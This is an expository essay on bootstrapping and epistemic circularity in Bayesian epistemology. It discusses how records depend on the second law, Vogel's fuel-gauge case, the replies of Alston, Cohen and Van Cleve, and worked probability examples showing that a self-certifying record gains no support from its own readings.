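# Can a Record's Reliability Be Justified Without Assuming the Regularity It Relies On? Bootstrapping and Circularity in Bayesian Epistemology

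## What does it mean for a record to rely on a regularity?

Bayesian epistemology studies how degrees of belief should change with new evidence. Much of the evidence in science comes from records such as notebooks, photographs, data files and memories. A record deserves trust only if certain regularities in the physical world hold, and scientists learned of those regularities largely from other records. Philosophers have long argued about whether this kind of circularity is a flaw. Some physicists now argue about it too, because every trustworthy record of the past seems to depend on a single law of physics.

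A physicist drops steel balls from measured heights, times the falls and writes the times in a notebook. The times fit Newton's laws of motion. Months later, a colleague reads the notebook and counts it as evidence for those laws. The colleague is assuming that the ink has stayed where the pen left it, that the paper has kept its shape, and that the physicist's brain held each reading until it was written down. But ink, paper and brains are matter, and they behave this way only if matter obeys laws of roughly the kind the colleague hopes to confirm.

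The colleague cannot test the law using only the present state of the laboratory. *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) points out that a law of motion relates the state of things at one time to their state at another. The colleague therefore needs to know how high the balls were in spring, and has to get that from the notebook. But marks on a page cannot establish by themselves that anyone did the experiment, so the colleague has to assume that someone did.

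The loop is tighter for the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system (very roughly, its disorder) almost never decreases. Milk spreads through coffee, for example, and does not gather back into a drop. People believe the law because of past experiments and everyday experience, which are now available only through records. Yet records of the past seem to be reliable only because the second law holds. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, call this circularity unavoidable and harmless, so long as the resulting picture of the world stays coherent and keeps predicting well. A year later, in a paper with Scharnhorst, they sounded more concerned, writing that nobody knows how to establish the second law without ultimately assuming it.

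If we doubt the ink in a notebook, we can compare the notebook with a photograph or an engraved plate. This comparison can't settle a doubt about the second law of thermodynamics, because the photograph and the plate also depend on that law.

### Records, reliability and regularities

A record is a present physical state that someone takes to carry information about another time. Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, use "memory system" in much this sense, and their examples include impact craters, footprints on a beach, diary entries and traces in the brain. They use "information" in a statistical sense, so a crater carries information about another time if someone who learns its present state can assign better probabilities to what happened then than someone who has not looked. The other time can also be in the future. Present observations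 of the climate carry information about the future climate, though most things people ordinarily call records concern the past.

Reliability is the strength of that statistical tie. Wolpert and his co-authors measure it by mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Reliability therefore belongs to the whole arrangement of diarist, pen and paper, not to any single entry, since a reliable diary can contain a mistake and a forged page can be true by luck. Mutual information alone is not quite enough, because a diarist who wrote "dry" on every wet day and "wet" on every dry one would produce a diary with as much of it as an honest one, yet mislead everyone who didn't know the words were swapped. A reliable record must also usually be right when people read it in the usual way.

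In *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher William Alston (1986) treats a source's reliability as its tendency to produce true beliefs in the kinds of situation where people normally use it. A source can have that tendency before anyone has compiled a track record for it, and even if it would fail in a world run by a deceiving demon.

A regularity is the law or stable pattern that has to hold for a record to be tied to what it records. A photograph relies on the film being uniform before exposure, light changing it in a known way, and the film staying as it is afterwards. If any of these failed, the dark patches would not be evidence of where light had fallen. The second law of thermodynamics is relevant to the uniform starting condition, which Wolpert and Kipper call the "ready state". They argue that putting film into this state raises entropy overall. The photographer doesn't need to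 know any of this, just as people trusted diaries for centuries before anyone had thought of thermodynamics.

### Entropy, with gas in a box

A hundred gas molecules are in the left half of a box, behind a partition, which is then removed. Only one way of assigning the molecules to the two halves puts all hundred on the left, while about 10²⁹ ways split them fifty-fifty. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that fit a large-scale description, so "evenly spread" has high entropy and "all on the left" has low entropy. Nearly all the arrangements the molecules can reach are spread out, so the gas spreads as they move. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, gives this as the modern reading of the second law: entropy that starts low is overwhelmingly likely, but not certain, to increase.

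The laws that govern the molecules are time-symmetric, meaning that if they allow a motion, they also allow its reverse. A film of two molecules colliding still shows a lawful collision when played backwards. If every molecule's velocity were reversed after the gas had spread, the gas would retrace its path into the left half without breaking any law of mechanics. So the direction in the second law cannot come from the laws of motion alone. In the box, it came from the starting condition, since somebody had put the gas on the left.

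### Being reliable, having reason to think so, and convincing a doubter

The notebook's reliability depends on the ink, the paper and the physicist's habits, but the colleague's justification for thinking it reliable depends on the colleague's reasons. Someone who finds a reliable notebook in a junk shop, with no idea who wrote it or why, may have no justification for trusting it. A reader who has made every sensible check may be justified in trusting a notebook that is a skilful forgery.

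Whether the colleague could persuade someone who doubts the notebook is a different matter, since it depends on what the doubter will grant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* separates "epistemic" showing, which takes a good argument from justified premises, from "dialectical" showing, which takes an argument the audience accepts as sound. "You could never convince a sceptic of that" is easily mistaken for "you have no reason to believe it". Alston's example is sense perception. Someone who rejects the senses even in practice will not be moved by an argument that uses observations as premises. But Alston holds that a person who relies on the senses without ever having thought about it can use the same argument to move from relying on them in practice to accepting outright that they are reliable.

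### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Bayesians measure how well evidence supports a claim with credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A prior credence is one held before the evidence in question, a posterior credence one held after it. Rovelli and Wolpert give Bayes' theorem in its textbook form, for a hypothesis A and evidence E:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

Here P(A | E) means the probability of A given E. Write the same equation for not-A, divide one by the other, and P(E) drops out. That leaves the form that is easiest to use:

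posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose someone wants to know whether it rained in a certain village on 3 March last year. It rains there on one March day in five, so the prior credence in rain is 0.2 and the prior odds are 1 to 4. A villager wrote "rain" in a diary under that date. The villager writes "rain" on 90% of rainy days and, through carelessness, on 5% of dry ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.90/0.05, or 18, which raises the odds to 18 to 4 and the credence to about 0.82.

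The calculation assumes the regularity through the 90% and 5% figures, which describe how the diarist and the ink behave. If damp had scrambled the pages so badly that "rain" was equally likely to appear under wet and dry days, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the credence would stay at 0.2, however crisp the handwriting looked.

Bayes' theorem relates the credences a person has at one time, so changing them in response to evidence requires a further rule, conditionalization. When a person learns E and nothing else, their new credence in each claim should equal their old credence in that claim given E. Before opening the diary, the reader had a credence of 0.2 in rain and 0.82 in rain given the diary entry, so on seeing the entry the reader raises their credence in rain to 0.82. Here E is that a page *now* has the word "rain" on it. The claim that rain fell last March goes beyond E, and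 its credence of 0.82 depends on assumptions about how words get onto pages and stay there.

The rule also needs a prior. Rovelli and Wolpert stress that everyone in science starts from some assumptions and then strengthens or weakens them, rather than building knowledge from data alone. Updating cannot raise a prior of exactly zero, because zero odds times any finite likelihood ratio are still zero.

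### The regress of justification

Perhaps the reader got the 90% and the 5% by comparing a few years of the diary with the log of a nearby weather station. In that case, the reader trusts the log because an engineer tested the rain gauge, and believes the engineer tested it because there is a certificate on file, which is another record.

Philosophers call this the regress of justification. The chain of reasons must either stop at a foundation, which is a belief that needs no support from other beliefs, return to a belief already in use and so form a circle, or go on forever. Foundationalists hold that all other justified beliefs rest on foundations. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by belonging to a system whose parts support one another, so they can accept circles that are rich enough. The endless chain has a few defenders, but it is of little use to someone with a finite number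 of records.

According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can show that the process is reliable. On this view, a reliable diary can justify a reader's belief about last year's weather even if the reader has never heard of the weather station.

Anyone who finds that too lenient will want the reader to know that the diary is reliable *before* learning anything from it. The encyclopedia's entry on epistemic circularity explains the problem with this requirement. If gaining knowledge from a source requires already knowing that it is reliable, and knowing that it is reliable requires already knowing that some of what it delivered was true, then neither piece of knowledge can come first. Checking the source against a second one raises the same problem for the second, and the number of sources is limited. The ancient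 sceptics knew this as the problem of the criterion.

Alston rejects the priority demand. If sensory experience cannot justify a belief without a justified belief that experience is reliable, the same doubt should apply to the combination of the two, and then to any larger combination offered in its place. The demands have to end somewhere, and Alston asks, "But if at some point, why not at the outset?" This looks right as an argument that the demand cannot apply everywhere, but it doesn't help us decide which sources to excuse. Alston admitted in later work that a crystal-ball gazer could likewise claim that if the ball is reliable, its track record can show that it is.

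### Circular premises, circular sources, circular rules

The word "circular" covers quite different faults. In the simplest case, the conclusion is among the premises. Alston calls this logical circularity, and it is also known as premise circularity. For example, "The notebook is reliable, therefore the notebook is reliable" is a valid argument, but nobody could learn anything from it.

Compare a reader who goes through the diary writing "under 3 March it has 'rain', and it did rain; under 4 March it has 'dry', and it was dry", and so on for a year, and who concludes that the diary is reliable. That conclusion appears nowhere among the premises. But if the reader's only way of knowing that it rained on 3 March was to look in the diary, every premise depends on the source under examination. This is epistemic circularity, support for a source's reliability that uses beliefs obtained from that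 source. (The diary case is an extreme form of it, bootstrapping, in which each output counts as true on its own word.)

Circularity is hard to avoid in general. Alston observes that we can check whether somebody saw a goldfinch outside the kitchen window by going to look, setting up a camera, or having a second instrument read the camera's film, but sooner or later a person has to use their eyes. He calls a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability depends on premises from that source, and he thinks memory is plausibly basic along with perception. The problem comes more from the human situation than from the logic, because creatures with some other access to the facts could use the same premises without circularity.

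A rule of inference, like a source, can be defended by an argument that relies on it. "Induction has mostly worked so far, so it will go on working" moves from a premise about the past to a conclusion about the future, and that step is itself an induction. A defender may try to support the step by claiming that nature is uniform. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the sceptic's reply that only inductive reasoning could establish that claim.

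The second-law loop resembles source circularity rather than premise circularity. Its premises are reports of what gases and engines did. Wolpert and his co-authors remark that no textbook or paper cites the second law to defend its data, and that a century ago nobody had grounds for thinking the law was needed for that. The circularity lies in the physics of how those reports survived. This adds a link to source circularity, because the source works only if the law it is used to support is true.

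That difference in form matters because an argument from p to p succeeds whatever the world is like, while an argument that draws on the source it defends can fail. A diary, for example, may record a downpour and a drought on the same date. Two centuries of thermodynamics notebooks could have been full of reports of coffee heating itself up on the desk. They aren't, but the argument's logical form can't settle how much support this provides, given that the notebooks can be trusted only if the regularity they rely on holds.

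## Why is it a fault to let a source certify itself?

Spending a year checking a diary against itself is obviously a waste of time, but it is surprisingly hard to say why. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave the problem its standard form in 2000, using a car as his example instead of a diary, and most of the later argument has been about his example.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Roxanne drives a car with a fuel gauge that works well. She doesn't know that it works well, and she has no reason to think that it doesn't. She simply believes whatever it reads. One day she decides to find out whether the gauge is reliable, but instead of putting a dipstick in the tank she looks at the gauge and reasons in steps that Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, sets out roughly like this:

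1. The gauge reads "F".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the gauge matched the tank.

She does the same the next day, and the day after that. Eventually she has a long list of matches without a single miss, and she infers by induction that the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this bootstrapping. (Philosophers of science also use the word for Clark Glymour's way of testing one part of a theory with the help of another, which is a different procedure.)

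Nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but Vogel argued that reliabilists seem unable to agree. The version of reliabilism that Briesen considers requires only that a belief come from a reliable process and that the believer have no defeater, meaning a reason to give the belief up. Roxanne gets step 1 from her eyesight, which is reliable. She gets step 2 from her habit of believing the gauge, which is reliable because the gauge is, whether or not she knows that. Step 3 is a deduction, and reliabilists usually grant that induction from a long track record is a reliable process. Roxanne has no defeaters at any step, so a reliabilist apparently has to accept that she is justified in believing the gauge reliable. Vogel concluded that reliabilism is false. His 2008 restatement, which Melchior quotes in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, raises the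 same problem with each line stated as something Roxanne *knows*.

If Roxanne had used a dipstick, step 2 would have come from the dipstick instead of the gauge, and the same list of matches would have been excellent evidence that the gauge was reliable. Richard Fumerton put the complaint more bluntly in 1995, in a passage the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: "You cannot use memory to justify the reliability of memory!"

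### Easy knowledge or none

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem does not affect only reliabilists. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge depends on evidence, and that a table's looking red is good enough evidence that it is red, even without a prior view about eyesight. In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, Cohen (2010) imagines this person testing their own colour vision while a friend across the room holds up coloured cards. The first card looks red, so the person infers that it is red and that their eyes got it right. They reason the same way about the next card, which looks green. After doing nothing but looking at enough cards, they conclude that their colour vision is reliable.

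What lets this happen is basic knowledge, Cohen's term for knowledge a person can get from a source before knowing that the source is reliable. Any theory that allows basic knowledge seems to let people turn it into knowledge of reliability far too easily. The obvious remedy is to forbid it, but that brings back the problem of the criterion. Cohen states the conflict for perception, and it generalizes to two claims:

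- *Reliability first.* Nobody gets a justified belief from a source unless they already have justification for thinking the source reliable.
- *Outputs first.* Nobody gets justification for thinking a source reliable unless they already have some justified beliefs that came from it.

If both are true, scepticism follows. Rejecting "reliability first" permits Roxanne's and the card-watcher's reasoning. Rejecting "outputs first" means finding some reason to trust the source that doesn't come from using it. This is no problem for a fuel gauge, which can be checked with a dipstick, but the dilemma is serious for what Alston called basic sources, such as perception and memory.

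A coherentist can say that beliefs about the world and beliefs about the reliability of our sources become justified together, so neither has to come first. Cohen tried a view of this kind in 2002 and later gave it up. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Van Cleve objects that the coherentist may go through exactly the same steps as Roxanne. The only difference is that the coherentist comes to know the premises and the conclusion at the same time, instead of knowing the premises first, and this doesn't make the knowledge any harder to get.

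Ernest Sosa's defense of such circles faces a similar objection. Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which is just true belief from a reliable source, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a coherent view of why the source is reliable. Roxanne starts with animal knowledge of the tank and bootstraps to animal knowledge about the gauge, which gives her the coherent view she needs for reflective knowledge of both. But she has done no further checking of the gauge. Jackson argues in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge* that the whole issue must be framed in terms of which belief has epistemic priority, and the failure of these two replies suggests that this is right.

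One could also grant that Roxanne knows the tank is full but deny that she knows the gauge is reading correctly. Melchior shows that knowledge would then not be closed under known entailment, meaning that I could deduce something from what I know and still not know it. Suppose I know from a thermometer that the temperature is 73 degrees, and I can see that the thermometer reads 73. These two facts entail that the thermometer is reading correctly, but on this view I could know both, see the entailment and still not know that the reading is correct. Most philosophers find this hard to accept. Melchior concludes that we are left with easy knowledge, closure failure or scepticism.

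Melchior also thinks that adding a second instrument doesn't help. If readings from two instruments could show that both are reliable, Roxanne could count the gauge in January as one source and the gauge in February as another, and use each to support the other's reliability. So anyone who objects to bootstrapping with one source should also object to it with two pooled sources. This argument seems to overlook that the gauge in January and the gauge in February would share any fault in the float, whereas a gauge and a dipstick wouldn't. Still, Melchior is right that having two sources is not enough by itself.

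### Can a circular argument justify anything?

Alston defended circular arguments of this kind before the Roxanne example appeared. One such argument starts from a large, carefully chosen sample of perceptual beliefs, 97% of which turn out to be true, and concludes that perception is reliable. To decide whether the circularity ruins this argument, Alston sets out three conditions for an argument to justify a belief. The believer must be justified in accepting the premises, the premises must support the conclusion, and the inference must be able to give the conclusion some justification it didn't already have.

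The circle would break the last condition if nobody could be justified in the premises without first being justified in the conclusion. That depends on what justifies a perceptual belief. Alston considers the principle that if it looks to you as though there is a tree, and you have no overriding reason to think otherwise, you are justified in believing that there is a tree. You rely on your eyes in practice, but the principle doesn't require you to be justified in believing them reliable. On this principle, the premises can be justified before the conclusion is, and the argument can then justify the conclusion.

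If you notice the circle, it may well feel like a charade to assume a conclusion in order to get premises for it. Alston thinks that a person who notices this may lose the confidence to draw the conclusion, but that the premises still support it if they carry the inference through.

Suppose somebody wants to *show* that every belief they rely on is justified, including their premises. To show that a particular perceptual belief is justified, they must appeal to a general principle like the one about the tree. On Alston's view, that principle is true only if perception is reliable, so they must already have shown that belief in the reliability of perception is justified. But this is what they set out to show, so the argument uses its own conclusion as a premise. Nobody, then, can have what Alston calls full reflective justification for believing that memory or perception is reliable, or for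 any belief that memory or perception produces. A person can have good reasons for trusting memory without being able to state them all.

Michael Bergmann made a similar defence in 2004. He called circular beliefs malignant when the believer doubts the source, or ought to, and benign otherwise. *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), a critical reply, reports that he concedes circular beliefs cannot answer a person's doubts about their own faculties, but counters that people rarely have such doubts. Suppose a mechanic warns Roxanne that gauges of this model tend to stick. She now has a reason to distrust every reading, and rereading the gauge won't remove it. Nobody disputes that if she still believed the gauge reliable because of its own readings, her belief would be malignant.

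The diagnosis is attractive because it explains what is useless about these arguments without condemning everyone who trusts their memory. But it has trouble with the original Roxanne, who hasn't met a mechanic and doesn't doubt her gauge, but simply doesn't know whether it works. Bergmann could reply that a driver who has no idea whether her gauge works *ought* to doubt it, but he would then need to explain why she ought to doubt her gauge when we needn't doubt our memories.

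*The Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses a case from Cohen (2005) that deliberately leaves out a doubter. A father tells his son that a table is red, and not white with red lights shining on it. The son believes him and is merely curious how he knows. "Oh that's easy", the father replies, and explains that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't white with red lights on it. This is a terrible answer, even though the son already believed him.

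Martin Davies had distinguished two uses of such an argument. One is deciding what to believe, given what one already believes, and the father's argument works for that. The other is settling a question, which requires treating it as open for the time being. The father's argument can't do that, because once the lighting is in question, the look of the table no longer counts for much. This distinction explains what the son was missing, but McBride thinks it leaves something out. "The table is red, so I'm not a brain in a vat being deceived about its colour" also fails to settle its question, yet it seems less bad than the father's answer. McBride's explanation is that the father could have checked the lights, whereas nobody can check whether they are a perfectly deceived brain in a vat. When there is no other route to a conclusion, we either know it by the easy route or don't know it at all.

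If McBride is right, bootstrapping is most objectionable when an independent check is available, as with a gauge in a car that also has a dipstick. That would help anyone defending the reliability of memory or the second law. But it seems odd that a bad test should improve when the alternatives disappear, and the view seems to be supported mainly by a determination to avoid scepticism.

*Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* (Melchior 2024) separates persuasion from justification entirely. On this account, internal coherence explains why bootstrapping persuades nobody, since it is rational to believe a conclusion *because of* an argument only if you believe enough of its premises. This requirement can hold whether or not the argument passes justification to its conclusion.

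### A crystal ball would pass the same test

Suppose Roxanne's gauge had been stuck on "F" since it left the factory. She would have looked at it every day, believed the tank was full, and recorded a match. Her notebook would show a perfect score until the car ran out of fuel. Thomas Reid made the same complaint in the eighteenth century about trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

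Alston's crystal-ball gazer raises the same problem. As Alston put it in 1993, to show only that a source can certify itself *if* it is reliable is "to offer a stone instead of bread". We want to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and self-certification passes them all.

Briesen tries to use the complaint to defend reliabilism. If people can bootstrap from any source, good or bad, then bootstrapping often produces false beliefs. So it is an unreliable process, and a reliabilist can reject Roxanne's conclusion on reliabilist grounds. Vogel had already considered this reply and given three reasons against it.

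The most familiar objection is that there is no principled way to say whether Roxanne is using "bootstrapping", which is unreliable, or "bootstrapping from a good gauge", which is reliable. Briesen answers that reliabilists have this problem everywhere. Someone who recognizes a maple through a closed window is identifying a familiar tree by sight, which is very reliable, but is also classifying a tree from behind a solid obstruction, which sounds very unreliable. Reliabilists need a way to choose the right description in the maple case, and they can require the same method to give the right answer for Roxanne.

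Vogel also asked how a chain of reliable steps could be unreliable as a whole. Briesen leaves that question to Jonathan Weisberg, who proposed a rule called No Feedback in 2010. Under this rule, if you infer an intermediate step from some premises and then a conclusion from that step, the step can't support the conclusion unless the premises alone do. "The gauge reads F" is no evidence that the gauge is reliable, so Roxanne can't turn it into evidence by first inferring "the tank is full".

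Vogel's remaining worry was that reliabilists need circular arguments to answer the sceptic. Briesen says that they don't need them against a sceptic who claims that none of our beliefs about the world are justified, because they can deny that justification always requires evidence. Briesen admits that they need circular arguments against a sceptic who claims that we are never justified in believing that our beliefs *are* justified, and is content to concede to that sceptic.

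This is a large concession for the reader of a notebook, who is left with justified beliefs about last spring's experiments but perhaps no justified belief that those beliefs are justified. The reply to Vogel's first worry is also somewhat unsatisfying. If reliabilists describe Roxanne's process so that it comes out unreliable, they get the right verdict, but they had to know it beforehand to choose that description.

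Other reliabilists change the theory. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, attributes the problem to too crude an understanding of "reliable". *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* adds the condition that a person must have tested a method appropriately using their other methods. This handles Roxanne's case, since it in effect requires her to check the gauge another way, such as with a dipstick. It is harder to see how it would help with a source that all the other methods depend on.

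A different response, given in *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014), is that, with some qualifications, there is nothing especially illegitimate about using a questionable source to evaluate itself. If Roxanne isn't entitled to trust the gauge about its own accuracy, that may be because she isn't entitled to trust it about petrol. Her mistake would then be at step 2 on the first day, before there was any list. This seems natural for a gauge of unknown quality, but it is "reliability first" again, and applied to memory it brings back the threat of scepticism.

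### A test that could not have gone badly

Cohen locates the absurdity in the fact that you know the result in advance. Before the friend lifts a single card, you know that each time you will judge that your eyes got it right, because you are going to read the colour off the look of the card. Seeing it happen can't then confirm anything. (In terms of probability, a "match" that was bound to occur whether or not the gauge works has a likelihood ratio of 1.)

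This isn't quite true of every such test. The colours might have flickered, or the same card might have looked red and then blue, and the fact that neither happened is slight evidence that your eyes are reliable. But if red things had always looked green to you, the test would not have revealed the error.

One way to explain the fault is to identify the step where the reasoning goes wrong. Vogel proposes a ban on using a rule to justify the belief that the same rule is reliable. Cohen replies with an oracle, who tells you that if your colour vision is ever right *n* times in a row, then it is reliable. You look at *n* cards, judge yourself right every time, and deduce that your vision is reliable. If the ban covers deductions, you can know the premises of this argument and deduce the conclusion without knowing it, so closure fails. If the ban covers only inductions, the oracle still lets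 you bootstrap. Cohen raises the same problem for Weisberg's No Feedback rule. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, object instead that No Feedback rules out good reasoning as well as bad. They argue that more modest restrictions, drawn from an older debate in the philosophy of science, are enough to protect reliabilism.

Cohen's answer is that no step is wrong. People often reason from a supposition. When a dog I know to be a pit bull runs towards us, I can say, "If pit bulls tend to be dangerous, we had better run," without knowing whether they are dangerous. I suppose that they are, work out what would probably follow, and then drop the supposition. If it is rational to infer "the card is red" from "the card looks red", I can also make that inference under a supposition, while the cards are still in the box. I suppose that the card looks red, infer that it is red, and then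 drop the supposition and conclude that if the card looks red, it is red. I can do the same for every other colour, so I have a reason to think my colour vision reliable before the test begins, and I learn only the cards' colours from looking at them.

This explains why such reasoning seems to get nowhere, and it also handles a case of Weisberg's. Starla knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence of today's paper, believes it, and becomes slightly more confident that the second sentence will be true. Her confidence shouldn't rise. As Cohen points out, someone who hasn't opened the paper could name its first sentence "Bill" and infer that Bill is true, which plainly gives them no new confidence in the second sentence. Starla has learned only what Bill says.

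In terms of the dilemma, Cohen keeps "reliability first" and rejects "outputs first", holding that we can have a reason to trust perception that doesn't come from perceiving anything. This is strange because whether human eyes work is a matter of fact, yet the argument that they do doesn't require using them. Cohen admits that this seems like pulling a rabbit out of a hat, but thinks that anyone who isn't a sceptic has to do the same.

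Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, argues that it does not. A card's looking red to me justifies me in believing that it is red. When I merely suppose that it looks red, I don't have that experience, so nothing yet justifies me in inferring that it is red. I could make the inference if I already knew that things that look red are generally red, but that is what I was trying to establish. Van Cleve also finds a tension in Cohen's position. Cohen says that I also need prior justification for trusting my eyes, but that can't be a further requirement if the card's looking red is enough to justify the belief.

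The objection is strong for perception, and Van Cleve extends it to memory, since seeming to remember eating eggs yesterday is also a state a person can be in. It less clearly protects notebooks and gauges. A reader who sees the word "rain" on a page infers a fact about last March's weather from a fact about ink, without experiencing the rain. If that inference is good without further support, the reader should be able to make it from a supposition. So Cohen's argument may apply to written records even if it fails for memories. But few people would say that a rule like "if the gauge reads F, believe that the tank is full" is good without further support.

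Van Cleve is more willing than most to accept this circularity. In 2003 he argued that externalism, which includes reliabilism, is the only alternative to scepticism. His 2015 paper gives a reason why some externalist element is hard to avoid. If a belief is justified, there must be facts that make it so, and these can't all be further facts about what is justified. At some point a person's situation has to justify a belief without depending on another justified belief. Van Cleve grants that this doesn't quite refute "reliability first", since the same situation might justify trust in the source at the same time. In *Bootstrap and rollback*, Kallestrup (2012) finds recent attempts to embrace bootstrapped knowledge inadequate and attributes the problem to a more general kind of epistemic circularity.

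The dispute was still going in 2025. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) asks why, if a method is legitimate, we shouldn't be able to use it to certify its own legitimacy. In *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning*, Michael Cohen (2025) argues that bootstrappers tacitly misapply a principle of perfect recall, roughly the assumption that a reasoner retains what they knew earlier. He claims only that this explains away some aspects of the problem.

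Some philosophers think that circularity is the wrong thing to blame. For example, a woman remembers hanging her keys on the hook but finds them in the fridge. She remembers similar incidents on Tuesday and the week before, and concludes that her memory is getting worse. Her evidence comes largely from her memory, but she would be foolish to ignore it. On this view, people reason by adjusting their beliefs to fit one another until the beliefs are stable, rather than by establishing each belief before moving on to the next. They may end up trusting a source less than they did at the start.

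That seems right about bad news. Good news from the same procedure should then count for something too, because if a woman's memories could have clashed with the contents of the fridge but didn't, she has learned something about her memory. Roxanne could not have found such a clash, since she relied only on the gauge to judge how much petrol was in the tank.

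## What does probability theory say about a record that vouches for itself?

Roxanne had nothing to compare her gauge with, and we can calculate how much difference that makes. Suppose that her gauge can show only "F" for full or "E" for empty. If it is reliable, it is always right, and if it is unreliable, it shows "F" or "E" with equal probability, whatever is in the tank. Her brother borrows the car every night and leaves the tank full half the time and empty half the time, with no pattern. Roxanne has no idea which kind of gauge she has, so she gives each a credence of 0.5.

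### Ten readings, with and without a dipstick

On the first morning the gauge reads "F". A reliable gauge reads "F" whenever the tank is full, which is half the time, and an unreliable gauge also reads "F" half the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so Roxanne's credence that the gauge is reliable stays at 0.5. More readings don't change this, because any particular run of ten has a probability of 1 in 1,024 whether or not the gauge is reliable.

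If she also has a perfect dipstick, she can check the gauge against it. A reliable gauge always agrees with the dipstick, while an unreliable one agrees by luck half the time, so each agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2. Ten agreements in a row have a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises her credence that the gauge is reliable from 0.5 to 0.999. Even someone who started at 0.01 would reach 0.91. A single disagreement would prove that the gauge was unreliable. Agreement is stronger evidence when the gauge has more possible readings. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* uses a gauge with five, for which the probability of ten lucky matches in a row would be about one in ten million.

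Roxanne still learns something about the petrol from the gauge alone, without the dipstick. If the gauge is reliable, "F" means that the tank is full, and if it is unreliable, the tank is full half the time. Her credence that the tank is full should therefore be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. This is the gauge's *expected reliability*, the average of the reliabilities it might have, weighted by her credence in each.

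She bootstraps by treating that 0.75 as a 1. Once she has written down "the tank is full" as a settled fact, she can credit the gauge with a match, which has a likelihood ratio of 2, and after ten days she will have awarded it the same 1,024 that the dipstick would have given. Her credence in ten straight matches should really be 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/1,024, which is barely more than 0.5. (Multiplying 0.75 by itself ten times would give 0.06, but that treats the days as independent, and they share a gauge.)

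A smaller mistake has the same effect to a lesser degree. Suppose Roxanne gives each reading a credence of 0.8. In the long run a reliable gauge is right every time and an unreliable one about half the time, so she can be 80% sure of every reading only if she is 60% sure that the gauge is reliable. By trusting each reading slightly too much, she has raised her credence that the gauge is reliable from 0.5 to 0.6 without checking anything. The same paper shows that this happens with any credence above the expected reliability.

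To ignore an untested record is also to assume something about its reliability. If Roxanne ignores the gauge to be safe and leaves her credence in a full tank at 0.5, she is treating the gauge as certainly random, and she has no evidence for that either.

### When the tank is usually full

Suppose that Roxanne's brother now leaves the tank full 90% of the time. A reliable gauge then reads "F" on 90% of mornings, while an unreliable one still reads "F" on 50%. One "F" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and raises her credence that the gauge is reliable from 0.5 to 0.64. One "E" has a ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and would lower it from 0.5 to 0.17. After ten mornings with nine "F"s and one "E", the combined ratio is about 40, and she can be 97.5% confident that the gauge is reliable without ever having checked the tank by other means.

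So a record can gain support from its own contents when they fit what the reader independently expects. The support depends on the 90% figure and on where Roxanne got it. If it came from her brother or from petrol receipts, it gives her a rough independent check on the gauge. But if she got it by noticing that the gauge usually reads "F", she is using the same readings twice, first to form the expectation and then as evidence that the gauge is reliable.

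The support also depends on what might be wrong with the gauge. If the tank is full half the time, as before, a reliable gauge has a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing "F" ten mornings in a row, while a gauge stuck on "F" is certain to. Ten such mornings therefore favour the stuck gauge by 1,024 to 1.

Some records include a statement of their own reliability, such as a logbook with "a true and complete account" on the cover. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* gives an example of this kind of self-endorsement. Raymond is visiting an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer every question incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" and the stranger says yes. If Raymond started with a credence of 1/3 in each possibility, he should now have a credence of 0.4 that the stranger is a knight and 0.4 that the stranger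 is a knave, since knaves also say yes. The answer only makes it less likely that the stranger is a fool.

### The prior equals the expected posterior

A general rule lies behind these numbers. Let R be the claim that the gauge is reliable. Either the gauge will read "F" or it will read "E", so the probability of R splits into two parts:

P(R) = P(R and F) + P(R and E)

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as:

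P(R) = P(R | F) × P(F) + P(R | E) × P(E)

If Roxanne conditionalizes, her credence in R will be P(R | F) after she sees "F" and P(R | E) after she sees "E". The right-hand side is therefore the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each, and her prior credence must equal this average. With the tank full 90% of the time, she expects an "F" with probability 0.7 and an "E" with probability 0.3, so the average is 0.7 × 0.643 + 0.3 × 0.167 ≈ 0.5, which is her prior credence.

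It follows that if one result of a test would raise her credence, another possible result must lower it. The two changes needn't be the same size, since a test may have a large chance of raising her credence a little and a small chance of lowering it a lot. But the more confident she is of getting a good result, the less that result can raise her credence, because a result she expected with probability q can multiply her credence by at most 1/q. If she was 99% sure of the result, her credence can grow by at most about one part in a hundred. Cohen's complaint about the coloured cards is that the tester knows the verdict before the test begins. In that case q is 1, so the verdict can't raise her credence.

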